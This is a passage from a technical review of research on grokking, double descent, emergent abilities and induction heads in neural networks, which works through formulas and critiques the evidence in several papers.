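They then switched to a harder task, (a + b)² modulo 113, with 3,000 examples. A rule that is harder to learn should raise the critical dataset size and so push the crossing point up, which would produce a dip at amounts of data that had shown little or none. The dip became much deeper, and test accuracy fell to zero at a hidden size of 24.

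This task probably changes the memorisation curve, although the researchers argued that it doesn't because, like addition, it treats a + b and b + a alike. Squares modulo 113 take only 57 different values, so storing an answer takes about 5.8 bits instead of 6.8, and a network of a given size can probably memorise more answers. Easier memorising would also deepen the dip. The result fits the framework either way, but it doesn't isolate the difficulty of the rule as the cause.

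### Turning addition into an emergent ability

Neither double descent nor grokking involves an ability that only large models have, so Huang and colleagues mixed two tasks to produce one. They took 3,000 examples of addition modulo 113, which a one-layer network with a hidden size of 64 can grok when trained on addition alone, and added between 3,000 and 6,000 subtraction questions with random answers, which the network could only memorise. A plus or minus sign in each question indicated the task.

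Networks ranged from one layer with a hidden size of 64 to eight layers with a hidden size of 1,024. The smaller ones memorised both sets of training examples and scored close to zero on new addition problems. Substantial test accuracy appeared only in networks about 1,570 times larger than the one that was enough for addition alone, so addition now looked like an emergent ability on a graph of accuracy against size.

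Huang and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A network trained on addition alone can fit the data with smaller weights by switching from its lookup table to the generalising circuit. When random answers are mixed in, the network has to keep the lookup table because no general rule produces them. They argue that it can devote extra weights to the rule for addition only when its capacity far exceeds the training data. They suggest that pretraining resembles this mixture, because a language model has to store many facts while it develops general skills such as multi-step reasoning.

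The experiment is a weak basis for the comparison with language models. If small networks failed because the random answers used up their capacity, doubling the number of random answers should have raised the required network size considerably, but it had hardly any effect. Huang and colleagues report this result without reconciling it with their explanation.

The cause is also unclear because both depth and width increased, whereas the earlier experiments used only one-layer networks. Besides how much it can store, an eight-layer network differs from a one-layer network in the computations it can perform and how easily it trains. Varying depth and width separately would show which of them mattered.

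Even the location of the threshold is uncertain. A common estimate of a transformer's size is 12 × layers × (hidden size)² weights, plus its embedding tables. By that estimate, the largest network had about 100 million weights and the smallest about 64,000, a ratio of nearly 1,600. So the reported threshold of 1,570 seems to lie at the top of the range, with no larger network to confirm it.

For each combination, the researchers did three training runs and reported the best, to show what each size could achieve. This makes an unreliable ability look like an established one. If 30% of runs at some size succeeded, at least one of three would succeed about two-thirds of the time. A graph of the best runs can therefore show a sudden jump even when the average rises slowly.

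Memorising and generalising can also coexist in small networks. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, describes experiments by Doshi and colleagues, who trained two-layer networks on arithmetic with a small share of wrong answers. The networks memorised the wrong answers and still learned the rule, and the memorised answers later faded. Relative to the amount of real arithmetic, these networks had far less to memorise than Huang and colleagues' did, but they show that having to memorise answers doesn't always stop a network from generalising.

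An experiment in Huang and colleagues' appendix supports a broader version of their idea. They split the network's feed-forward layers, which do most of the storing, into two sections and let each section process only one of the tasks. With 3,000 examples of each task, addition then emerged at a much smaller network size. The two tasks evidently interfere with each other when they share weights. The random answers may take up space that addition needs, as the researchers believe, or each training step that helps one task may disturb the other, however much space is left. The result fits both explanations, because giving each task its own section would fix either problem.

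In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues describe their exclusive focus on algorithmic tasks as a notable limitation and call for work on more realistic tasks and models. They claim less in another version of the paper, on the reviewing site OpenReview. Its subtitle is "A Comprehensive Study on Algorithm Task" instead of "A Perspective from Circuits Competition", and in the abstract they mention an interplay between memorisation and generalisation but not circuits.

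### Timing memorisation and generalisation separately

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime p, using half of the questions for training. They found that grokking does not begin at the size where a network first becomes able to memorise its training set, as one would expect if capacity determined when grokking occurs. Many networks with ample room to memorise everything generalised without delay.

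To establish this, they measured capacity by training small networks on random answers and counting the bits each one stored. With 115 symbols to choose from, a network that assigns all its probability to the right answer has stored log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits for that example, while one that spreads its probability evenly has stored none. The most bits a network stored grew in proportion to its size, by about 0.785 bits for each additional weight.

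The amount of information in a training set of random answers is

K = α · p(p − 1) · log₂(p + 2)

α is the share of possible questions used for training. There are p(p − 1) possible questions, because division by zero is excluded, and p + 2 is the number of symbols (the p numbers plus the division and equals signs). For p = 113 and α = 1/2, there are 6,328 training examples and K is about 43,300 bits. Dividing K by 0.785 gives about 55,000 weights, the size at which a model could just memorise the examples. Song and Ye's fit to the observed onsets of grokking implies about 140,000 weights for the same p, roughly two and a half times as many.

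They proposed that timing explains the difference. For each size and prime they measured two times. The generalising time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on held-out division questions. The memorising time is the number it needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random answers with the same information content. Bigger networks are faster at both, but the memorising time falls more steeply:

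generalising time ≈ 8.0·10⁸ · p^(−0.45) · P^(−1.11)

memorising time ≈ 2.9 · e^(15.5 f)

P is the number of weights and f is the share of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill. At p = 113, a network with 150,000 weights should need around 880 epochs to memorise and 170 to generalise, so it should learn the rule before it memorises the examples. With 300,000 weights, the estimates are about 50 and 80 epochs, so the network should memorise first and then grok. The two formulas give equal times near 240,000 weights.

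Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the measured curves crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The crossing predicted this onset better than the network's capacity or the prime alone, but it was consistently too high, with a median error of about 48%. Because the error varied with the task (for addition, the crossing was typically about 2.4 times the observed onset), the method needs recalibrating for each new setting.

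The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because there are only ten points and larger primes mean larger datasets, which push up both the crossing and the onset. Song and Ye also caution that the predictor and the outcome are not independent, since they read the generalising time and the delay off the same accuracy curves, with slightly different thresholds. They tried other training settings too, but often couldn't locate both sizes. When they varied depth, they located both in only 2 of 25 cases.

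Their definition of grokking is also loose. All ten seeds must show a delay, but a delay of one epoch is enough. At p = 113, near the onset, the shortest delays were two or three epochs, or about 25 to 40 training steps. In Power and colleagues' division run, the delay was nearly a million steps. An account of where the first small delay appears may not explain why some delays grow so long.

Song and Ye predict that no network of any size will grok consistently for primes above p ≈ 168, where their fitted formulas leave no range of sizes in which memorising is faster. This range narrows as p increases because the number of training examples grows roughly as p², so memorising takes longer. They had fitted the formulas only to primes up to 139, so the prediction was an extrapolation, although they describe the comparison with later runs as retrospective.

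Grokking became rarer as the primes grew, but it didn't stop at 168. Some network sizes still grokked with all ten seeds at 173, 181 and 191, while none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199. The exceptions above 168 fall within the limit's 95% interval of 149 to 193. The limit also depends on requiring all ten runs to show a delay, which ruled out one size at p = 197 where eight did. When Song and Ye gave networks at p = 197 a smaller share of the questions, which left less to memorise, consistent grokking returned, as their formulas had implied.

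The capacity measurement also bears on Huang and colleagues' emergence experiment. Their largest mixture contained 9,000 examples. At 6.85 bits each, that is about 62,000 bits, which roughly 79,000 weights could store at 0.785 bits per weight. Yet addition seems to have emerged only at around 100 million weights, more than 1,000 times as many. The 0.785 figure comes from networks with a different design, so it may be off, but it is unlikely to be off by a factor of 1,000. Networks much smaller than the threshold therefore already had plenty of room to store the examples.

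### Efficiency and speed

In Varma and colleagues' theory, efficiency determines which circuit the network ends up using, and speed determines whether there is a delay. Huang and colleagues developed the efficiency part of the theory, while Davies and colleagues and Song and Ye developed the speed part. The two parts can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

Ungrokking, in Varma and colleagues' sense, is better explained by how efficient each circuit is than by how fast it is learned. The network already answers every training question correctly, so it wouldn't return to memorising just because memorising is faster to learn. Weight decay would push it back, though, if memorising gave the same answers with smaller weights. Speed better explains why some small networks generalise at once even though they have room to memorise. Efficiency can explain why they end up generalising,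 but not why they never pass through a stage of pure memorising.

Davies and colleagues' experiments add another case of grokking that weight decay can hardly explain. With their learning rate of 10⁻³ and weight decay of 10⁻⁵, each step in the usual implementation shrinks the weights by one part in 100 million, or about 0.4% over 400,000 steps. Their networks grokked even though this is far too little shrinkage to remove a lookup table.

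The effect of weight decay on timing gives a more quantitative comparison. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* offers a simple derivation in which weight decay is the only force still acting once the training loss is near zero. The weights then shrink exponentially, and the time to generalise is

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w*) / γ

where w₀ is the initial weight norm, w* the norm of the generalising solution and γ the rate of decay. Ten times the weight decay should make generalisation ten times faster. Song and Ye varied weight decay a hundredfold at p = 113 and found that a tenfold increase made it only about 3.3 times faster. Weight decay clearly helps, but waiting for the norm to shrink can't be the whole explanation of the delay.

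For emergent abilities, the two accounts give different reasons why small models fail. Huang and colleagues' smaller networks had settled on memorising if efficiency is the obstacle, and more training would not have helped, whereas they would eventually have learned addition if the obstacle is speed. A test score of zero is consistent with both accounts. Training the small networks on the mixture for many times longer would help to distinguish them, but continued failure would be hard to interpret, since one of Varma and colleagues' networks improved after a plateau of 10 million epochs.

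Speed is also hard to use for forecasting. The memorising time can be measured in advance by training a network on random answers, but measuring the generalising time means training a network until it generalises, by which point the jump has already happened. Song and Ye could estimate the generalising time for larger primes only because division modulo 139 and division modulo 197 are versions of one task. To forecast an ability that no existing model has, a developer would first need a series of easier versions of the same task.

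## Mathematical models that produce jumps without competing circuits

The explanations so far divide what a network learns into a part that memorises and a part that generalises. Researchers have also reproduced grokking, double descent and emergence in models simple enough to solve mathematically, some of which contain nothing like a circuit. If a model without circuits produces the same curve as a real network, that curve is weak evidence for competing circuits in the network.

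### Double descent in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, and training chooses the weights, or *coefficients*. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) calculates how the model's test error changes as features are added, in the limit of large datasets. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives exact formulas for datasets of any size.

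Suppose a linear model is trained on n examples, each with d features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The target for each example is β·x plus noise of variance s², where x is the list of features and β is the list of true coefficients. Training minimises the squared error. If d is larger than n, infinitely many choices of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the *minimum-norm* solution. Hastie and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches this solution without weight decay if the coefficients start at zero.

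Apart from unpredictable noise, the test error is the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. Part of it is *variance*, which comes from noise in the training answers. The rest is *bias*, which would remain even without that noise.

The variance below the threshold follows from looking at one feature at a time. The data reveal a feature's coefficient only through the part of that feature that the other d − 1 features can't reproduce. Call the squared length of that part q. Noise then adds an expected squared error of s²/q to the coefficient. With bell-curve features, q follows a chi-squared distribution with n − d + 1 degrees of freedom, for which the average of 1/q is 1/(n − d − 1). Adding up all d coefficients gives

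variance = s²·d / (n − d − 1), if d ≤ n − 2

Above the threshold, examples and features swap roles. Noise in one training answer enters through the part of that example's feature list that the other n − 1 examples can't reproduce, which has d − n + 1 degrees of freedom. Adding up all n examples gives

variance = s²·n / (d − n − 1), if d ≥ n + 2

When d is n − 1, n or n + 1, the average is infinite, because q comes too close to zero too often.

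Bias appears only above the threshold. The minimum-norm solution is a combination of the n training examples, so it can vary in only n of the d dimensions. A random set of n dimensions captures a share n/d of the squared length of β on average. If that squared length is r², then

bias = r²·(1 − n/d)

The table shows the results for 100 training examples. In the last column, r² is set to five times s², so always predicting zero would give an error of 5.

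| Features d | Variance ÷ s² | Bias ÷ r² | Total ÷ s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 98 | 98.0 | 0 | 98.0 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 4.61 |

The error peaks where the model can just fit the training data because there is then almost no choice of coefficients. Matching the noise in the training answers may take huge coefficients, which produce wild predictions on new inputs. With 1,000 features, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The set with the smallest coefficients overall spreads each adjustment over many of them, so the noise adds little error to new predictions.

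The total rises again between 200 and 1,000 features because each row of the table is a different problem. The true answer always depends on all d features, and 100 examples reveal a smaller share of 1,000 coefficients than of 200. Belkin and colleagues also studied cases where the problem stays fixed and only the model changes. In one case, the answer depends on 100 features, and the model uses a random selection of them to fit 40 training examples. With r² = 1 and s² = 0.04, their formula gives a total test error, noise included, of 1.04 for a model with no features, about 26 for one with 38, and 0.67 for one with all 100. The largest model has the lowest error, although the usual initial fall in error is missing.

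The peak also depends on the training method. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which works like weight decay. Hastie and colleagues found that, in this setting, ridge regression with the best-tuned penalty has no peak and beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of features to examples.

Huang and colleagues attribute the recovery in accuracy to larger networks switching from memorising to using the rule. Linear regression involves no such switch, because the same coefficients carry both the signal and the noise at every size. Its error falls past the threshold because the effect of the noise gets diluted. The same curve can therefore have at least two causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also attributes the peak mainly to variance, and adds that double descent doesn't mean larger models always generalise better.

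In this model, anyone who knows n can predict where the peak will be. But the model's features are fixed, whereas neural networks usually learn theirs. Hastie and colleagues warn that the parallel with neural networks holds only when training barely changes a network's weights.

### Grokking as late feature learning

A network whose weights barely move is in the *lazy* regime. Its output is then approximately

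f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the list of starting weights, and ∇f(w₀, x) measures how much a small change in each weight changes the output. These values stay fixed during training, so they act as features, and training the network amounts to linear regression on them. In the *rich* regime, the weights move far enough to change the features.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network groks when it first fits the training data with its unsuitable starting features and learns better ones only later. They demonstrated this on a task where the answer is y = ½(β·x)², so only one direction in the D-dimensional input matters. Their network has N neurons with weight vectors wᵢ:

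f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The number α scales the output, and ε sets how much the neurons respond to squares. Multiplying this out gives

f(x) = α·w̄·x + (αε/2)·xᵀMx

where w̄ is the average weight vector and M is the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. A perfect solution has w̄ = 0 and an M that responds only to the direction β. At the start, w̄ is close to zero and M treats all directions alike.

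If ε is small, the network changes its linear part first, because that is the easiest way to reduce the training error. A linear function can't represent a square, so test loss rises while training loss falls. In the example Kumar and colleagues analysed in detail, M began to align with β after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, and test loss then fell. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm rose during training.

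A large α lengthens the delay. When the output is multiplied by a large number, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training data, so the features hardly change. With a small α, the network learns useful features from the start and there is no delay.

Grokking also depends on the amount of data. The number of examples needed to learn a quadratic function grows like D² with fixed features, but only roughly like D if the network learns its features. Grokking is possible when there are too few examples for the starting features but enough to learn better ones. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the network failed to generalise from 50 examples and grokked with 120, while with 500 its training and test losses fell together.

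Kumar and colleagues then tried modular addition. A two-layer network grokked addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and its weight norm again rose. On the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, lowering α alone removed the delay. Raising weight decay fivefold also removed it, but raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 at that higher weight decay brought the delay back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay speeds up grokking by pushing the network out of the lazy regime.

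Two other theoretical papers also explain grokking without competing circuits. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) attributes grokking to starting weights that are too large relative to the targets, and recommends rescaling either. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a quick lazy fit followed by a slow drift towards solutions with smaller norm. It notes that without weight decay, the change tends to come much later and be less sharp.

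Kumar and colleagues agree with Varma and colleagues that a network first fits the data one way and later finds a better way. They reject the claim that the later way replaces the early one because it needs a smaller weight norm, since in their examples its norm was larger. This is weak evidence against the efficiency theory, because the theory compares norms at equal output, and a network's total norm can also rise when its outputs grow. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight norm as unclear.

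The lazy-training account does not easily explain Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which grokked with weight decay on even though its loss soon departed from the linear approximation. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the move from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary. They also have no precise formula for the length of the delay.

### A formula for the delay

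Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derived such a formula by simplifying further. In their model each input has one useful feature, equal to ε times the correct label y, which is +1 or −1. It also has d noise features that are unrelated to the label. The output is

f = u·v·(useful feature) + w·(noise features)

with trainable u, v and w. If θ = εuv, the first term equals θy, so θ measures how much of the signal the model has learned. A perfect classifier could ignore the noise features altogether, but by chance they correlate slightly with the labels in the training set, so the model can use them to memorise.

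When u and v start out equal, θ changes at the rate

dθ/dt = 2ε·(1 − θ − a·w)·θ − 2λθ

where λ is the weight decay and a measures those chance correlations. The factor ε makes learning slow if the signal is weak, and the factor θ makes it slow if θ starts near zero. The noise weights w adjust much faster. They soon settle near (1 − θ)·b, where b is the set of weights with which the noise features alone would best fit the labels.

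One experiment used 400 examples and 360 noise features. By a rough calculation, the noise features alone can classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly, while accuracy on new examples stays near 50%. Fitting the noise also slows learning of the signal, because it removes about nine-tenths (d/n, or 360/400) of the error that would otherwise drive θ upwards.

Test accuracy depends on the ratio of θ to the length of w. The squared length of b is about d/(n − d − 1), which is about 9 here. This is the same variance term as in linear regression with s² = 1. As a result, the model can be halfway to learning the signal and get only about 63% of new examples right. It reaches 95% when θ is about 0.83. With 395 noise features instead of 360, θ would have to reach about 0.94 for the same accuracy. So the variance that causes the double-descent peak also prolongs grokking when the number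 of noise features is close to the number of examples.

Without weight decay, the time to reach a target accuracy is approximately

T ≈ 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)) · ln[ (1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ)) ]

where θ₀ is the starting value of θ and δ the value it needs. With ε = 0.01, d/n = 0.9 and δ = 0.83, the first factor is 500. If θ₀ is 0.001, T is about 4,250, measured in units of the learning rate times the number of steps. Halving ε doubles the delay, while a starting value ten times smaller adds only about 1,150. Gning and Dohmatob simulated training on random datasets and found that the times matched their predictions.

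Weight decay isn't necessary in this model, and it can delay or prevent generalisation. It also shrinks u and v, so θ levels off at 1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/n)), or at zero if that is negative. In the example, with λ = 0.0001, θ would level off at 0.9 and the delay would grow to about 5,200. With λ = 0.001, θ would fall to zero and the model would never generalise. In modular addition, by contrast, stronger weight decay usually speeds up generalisation. Whether weight decay helps evidently depends on which parts of the solution it shrinks.

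The formula can predict when the jump will happen, but only for someone who knows the strength of the signal and how much of it the model starts with. The useful feature is also present from the start, so the model only has to amplify it. Gning and Dohmatob say the natural next step is to study models that have to discover their features.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Grokking and double descent both concern a single task. A language model learns many things at once, and its pretraining loss averages over them. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed how abrupt gains in individual skills could add up to a smooth scaling law. They assume that knowledge comes in units called *quanta*, such as a fact or a small algorithm, and that a model learns each quantum either completely or not at all. They also assume that it learns the most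 often used quanta first.

They also assume that use follows a power law. If quanta are numbered from the most to the least used, number k helps to predict a share of the tokens equal to

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is now the exponent of the power law and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Each token depends on one quantum. Its loss is b before the model has learned that quantum and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta therefore has the average loss

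L = a + (b − a)·(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ a + (b − a)/(α·ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

The sum of the remaining shares is close to a power law. The table gives this sum for α = 0.4, b = 1 and a = 0.

| Quanta learned | Average loss | Fall in average loss from the next quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.314 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.127 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.00002 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of quanta multiplies the average loss by about 0.4. Each new quantum reduces the loss on its own tokens from 1 to 0, but the thousandth lowers the average loss by only 0.04%.

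A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with skills that appear abruptly, and it doesn't show when a model will learn a particular skill. Two skills could swap places in the learning order without changing the curve. Predicting when a skill will appear requires knowing its frequency in the training text, which the curve doesn't contain. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast future abilities by estimating how often each would help the model predict text.

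Such a forecast could start from a skill that has already appeared. Suppose model size is the only limit and every quantum takes up the same number of weights. If one skill is used a tenth as often as another, it comes 10^(1/(α+1)) times later in the order and needs a network that many times as large, which is about 5 times for α = 0.4. If data is the limit instead, and a model must see a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a skill, the rarer skill needs ten times as much data.

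To test whether training can work this way, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. In networks with one hidden layer, the average loss fell roughly as a power law with network size, data and training time, while most subtasks went from unsolved to solved fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. Because the researchers had built the separate subtasks and the power law into the data, the experiment shows only that the mechanism can work.

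The evidence is weaker for language. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text, and measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss on some tokens fell abruptly at a particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens draw on several quanta. An ordinary gradual process would produce the same pattern, and they concede that it might be the simpler explanation. They had only one run per size, so some of the abrupt drops may be noise.

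They also looked for the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which weights mattered to each prediction. Many groups shared a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank, with an exponent of about −1.24. The model's scaling law implied −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this is weak confirmation. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found a power law in how often positions occur in the games of AlphaZero, a game-playing program. This supports the assumption about frequencies in game-playing, but not the assumption that skills are indivisible.

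### Whether these models describe the same contest

Defenders of circuit competition can reply that most of these models describe the same competition in less detail. Kumar and colleagues match the lazy regime to memorising and the rich regime to generalising. Gning and Dohmatob based their model partly on work by Merrill and colleagues, who explained delayed generalisation as competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises and a sparse one that generalises. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as a computational module, which could well be a generalising circuit. Davies and colleagues had already described the competition in terms of patterns, without saying which weights encode them.

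The reply works well for grokking but poorly for linear regression, where no rule ever replaces stored answers. It also makes the circuit view harder to test. If every quick, poor fit followed by a slow, good one counts as circuit competition, the view no longer implies anything about separate sets of weights, efficiency or a critical dataset size.

Removing the part of the network that memorises during the delay can help tell the explanations apart. In Kumar and colleagues' quadratic example, deleting the linear part early on wouldn't help, because the network hasn't yet learned the direction that matters. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, deleting the noise weights would give perfect test accuracy from the start, since θ is already positive. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in modular addition, the network generalised earlier, though not from the start. This suggests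 that late feature learning explains the first part of the delay and interference from memorised answers explains the rest.

Competition also implies that memorising slows the learning of the general rule. Song and Ye measured how long each takes on separate datasets and left the question of whether they interfere to future work. Researchers could test this by repeatedly erasing the memorised answers during training, keeping the examples the same, and checking inside the network whether the generalising circuit forms sooner. If it forms at the same training step as it does without erasing, the two processes just run at different speeds, and memorising hides the generalising circuit without delaying it.

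Differences in speed don't explain ungrokking, but explaining it doesn't require separate circuits either. With fewer examples, more solutions fit the data, and weight decay may lead the network to one that has a smaller weight norm and doesn't generalise.

The quantization model and circuit competition give different explanations for why emergent abilities appear only in larger models. If a skill's frequency determines when it is learned, making it more common in the training data should let smaller models learn it. If memorisation crowds the skill out, reducing the number of unrelated facts should do the same, even when the skill's frequency doesn't change. Huang and colleagues' results from training on a mixture of addition and random answers fit neither explanation well. The rule for addition applied to thousands of training examples and each random answer to only one, so a network that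 learned in order of frequency would have learned addition first, but the small networks didn't learn it. Crowding out doesn't explain why doubling the number of random answers made so little difference. An experiment that varied the skill's frequency and the number of random answers separately, with several seeds at each model size, would show which of them changes how large a model must be to learn the skill.

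## Measurements inside a training run that come before a jump

Most sudden gains in a language model are too small to show in its average loss. The exception comes early in training, when transformers with at least two layers abruptly become better at using what came earlier in a text, and their loss falls more steeply for a while. Researchers have worked out which parts of small models produce this gain, so it has become the usual test case for measurements that might predict a jump.

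### How a model learns to continue a repeated sequence

Transformers move information between tokens through attention heads. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a *query*, and for each earlier token it computes a list called a *key*. It then copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match the query.

An *induction head* uses this mechanism to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B and later another A, the head finds the B that followed the first A and raises the probability that B comes next. This works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred in the training text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) illustrates this with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. Once the heads had formed, models predicted the end of "Dursleys" much better, because the name had appeared earlier. They got worse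 at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

An induction head can't find B on its own, because B doesn't contain information about which token came before it. The induction head relies on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each token. B's key then contains information about A, so the query from the second A matches it.

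Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how much a model gains from the extra context. The difference started below 0.15, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for large models is 1 to 2% of training. The researchers identified these heads by showing the models random sequences of tokens twice, so that the models could predict the repeat only by copying. One-layer models did not develop induction heads or show the rise.

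To test whether the heads caused the gain, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of the network so that induction no longer needed a previous-token head. They replaced each key with a blend of two neighbouring keys:

new key of token j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

Here k_j is the ordinary key of token j, and s is a learned value between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did acquire the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. The researchers also deleted heads from small attention-only models and found that nearly all the benefit from context came from induction heads.

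Their evidence for large models was only correlational, and they had just 15 checkpoints for some of these models. Later work adds some causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on an artificial sequence task when researchers disabled their induction heads. A 3-billion-weight model became much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

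The experiment with blended keys suggests a cause of sudden gains that doesn't involve competition with stored answers. An induction head can't work until the network has a way to mark each token with the one before it, so part of the delay may be the time that component takes to form. If so, the previous-token head, which does this marking, should form first and could serve as a warning. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) found this order in a small language model, where previous-token heads formed in one stage of training and induction heads in the next. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studied the same model with a different internal measure, which began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and then rapidly sometime before step 10,000.

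### A formula for the formation time

Induction heads form so regularly that their timing can be estimated before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different *batch sizes* (the number of text sequences processed in each step) and *context sizes* (the number of tokens in each sequence). They took the formation time to be the step at which the strongest induction head began to improve quickly, and fitted the formula

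U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of training steps, B the batch size and C the context size. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the heads should begin to form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch to 32 sequences brings this forward to about 2,170 steps, but the model will have read 71 million tokens by then. Larger batches therefore save steps and use more text.

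The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but the token counts cover such a wide range that a forecast could be off by a third and barely change the correlation. Aoyama and colleagues also estimated the constants from the same runs they were predicting. They did repeat six combinations of settings with two more seeds each, and the formation times changed little.

Model size made no significant difference to the timing in models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. This is surprising because *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that larger models learned a simple repetition task sooner. However, the two studies timed different events. An attention head may start to form at the same point in every model but take longer to produce correct answers in a small one.

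The researchers also looked at whether the heads form at all. In models with a context of 16 tokens or fewer, they never did. To find out what else matters, the team generated text with controlled amounts of repetition and trained 60 models on it. They varied how often a token recurs and how reliably the same token follows it again. Their fitted boundary between success and failure is

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^−0.378

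For a small model to develop induction heads, the same successor must follow about 37% of the time if one token in ten completes a recurrence, and 89% of the time if only one in a hundred does. One can therefore forecast from these two statistics of a training text whether the heads will develop, at least for text generated in this way.

The formula's prediction is more useful to a developer planning a run than a warning during training, because it comes before any money is spent on the run. But researchers could find the formula only because they could measure induction precisely and train many cheap models in which induction had already appeared.

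### Routing patterns in a larger model

Induction heads form once, early, in almost every model. Skills such as mathematics and programming improve much later and less uniformly. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for grokking in these skills, using ten evenly spaced checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMoE, an openly available language model with 7 billion weights.

OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues recorded which experts handled a text in each layer and called this sequence the text's pathway. They then computed two measures:

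- *Pathway distance* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's pathway into another's. If one text goes through experts 3, 1 and 5 in a layer, and another through 3, 1 and 7, that layer adds one substitution.
- *Pathway consistency* describes how smoothly a single text's routing changes from one layer to the next.

The researchers computed both measures on training texts that the model had "memorised", meaning that its loss on each text had become low and stayed close to its final value. They lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry.

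After the loss on these texts levelled off, their pathways kept growing more alike, and routing became more consistent across layers. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model developing shared ways to process related texts. In mathematics, test accuracy correlated at −0.95 with pathway distance and 0.92 with pathway consistency, but only −0.04 with training loss. Correlations for the two routing measures were similar in the other three subjects.

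These correlations rest on very few checkpoints, because Li and colleagues used only those from after accuracy began its lasting rise. The rank correlations for mathematics, which include 0.9487 and −0.2108, match the values that four checkpoints produce when two of them tie. Any two quantities that move steadily over four checkpoints will correlate strongly, whether or not they are connected. Because earlier checkpoints were excluded, the result also doesn't show that the routing measures change before accuracy rises, so it isn't evidence that they give early warning. They may still be a way to track progress already under way with little computation.

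Pathway distance would be awkward to use as a warning of a jump, because a low value can mean either that the model is untrained or that it has started to generalise. The distance is small at the start of training, when nearly all texts take the same route through the model. It grows as the model learns to treat texts differently, and later shrinks again.

Li and colleagues conclude that OLMoE groks locally, memorising different groups of data at different times and solving the related test questions later. They acknowledge that it shows nothing like the single, synchronised jump seen in small networks. Even this local grokking differs in several ways from grokking on modular arithmetic.

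In modular arithmetic, training and test questions follow the same rule, but here the researchers matched training texts to benchmark questions using a measure of similarity in meaning. A model may learn to predict the wording of web pages about mathematics long before it can solve a problem, because solving problems is harder. The delay could therefore occur without the model switching from memorized answers to a general rule.

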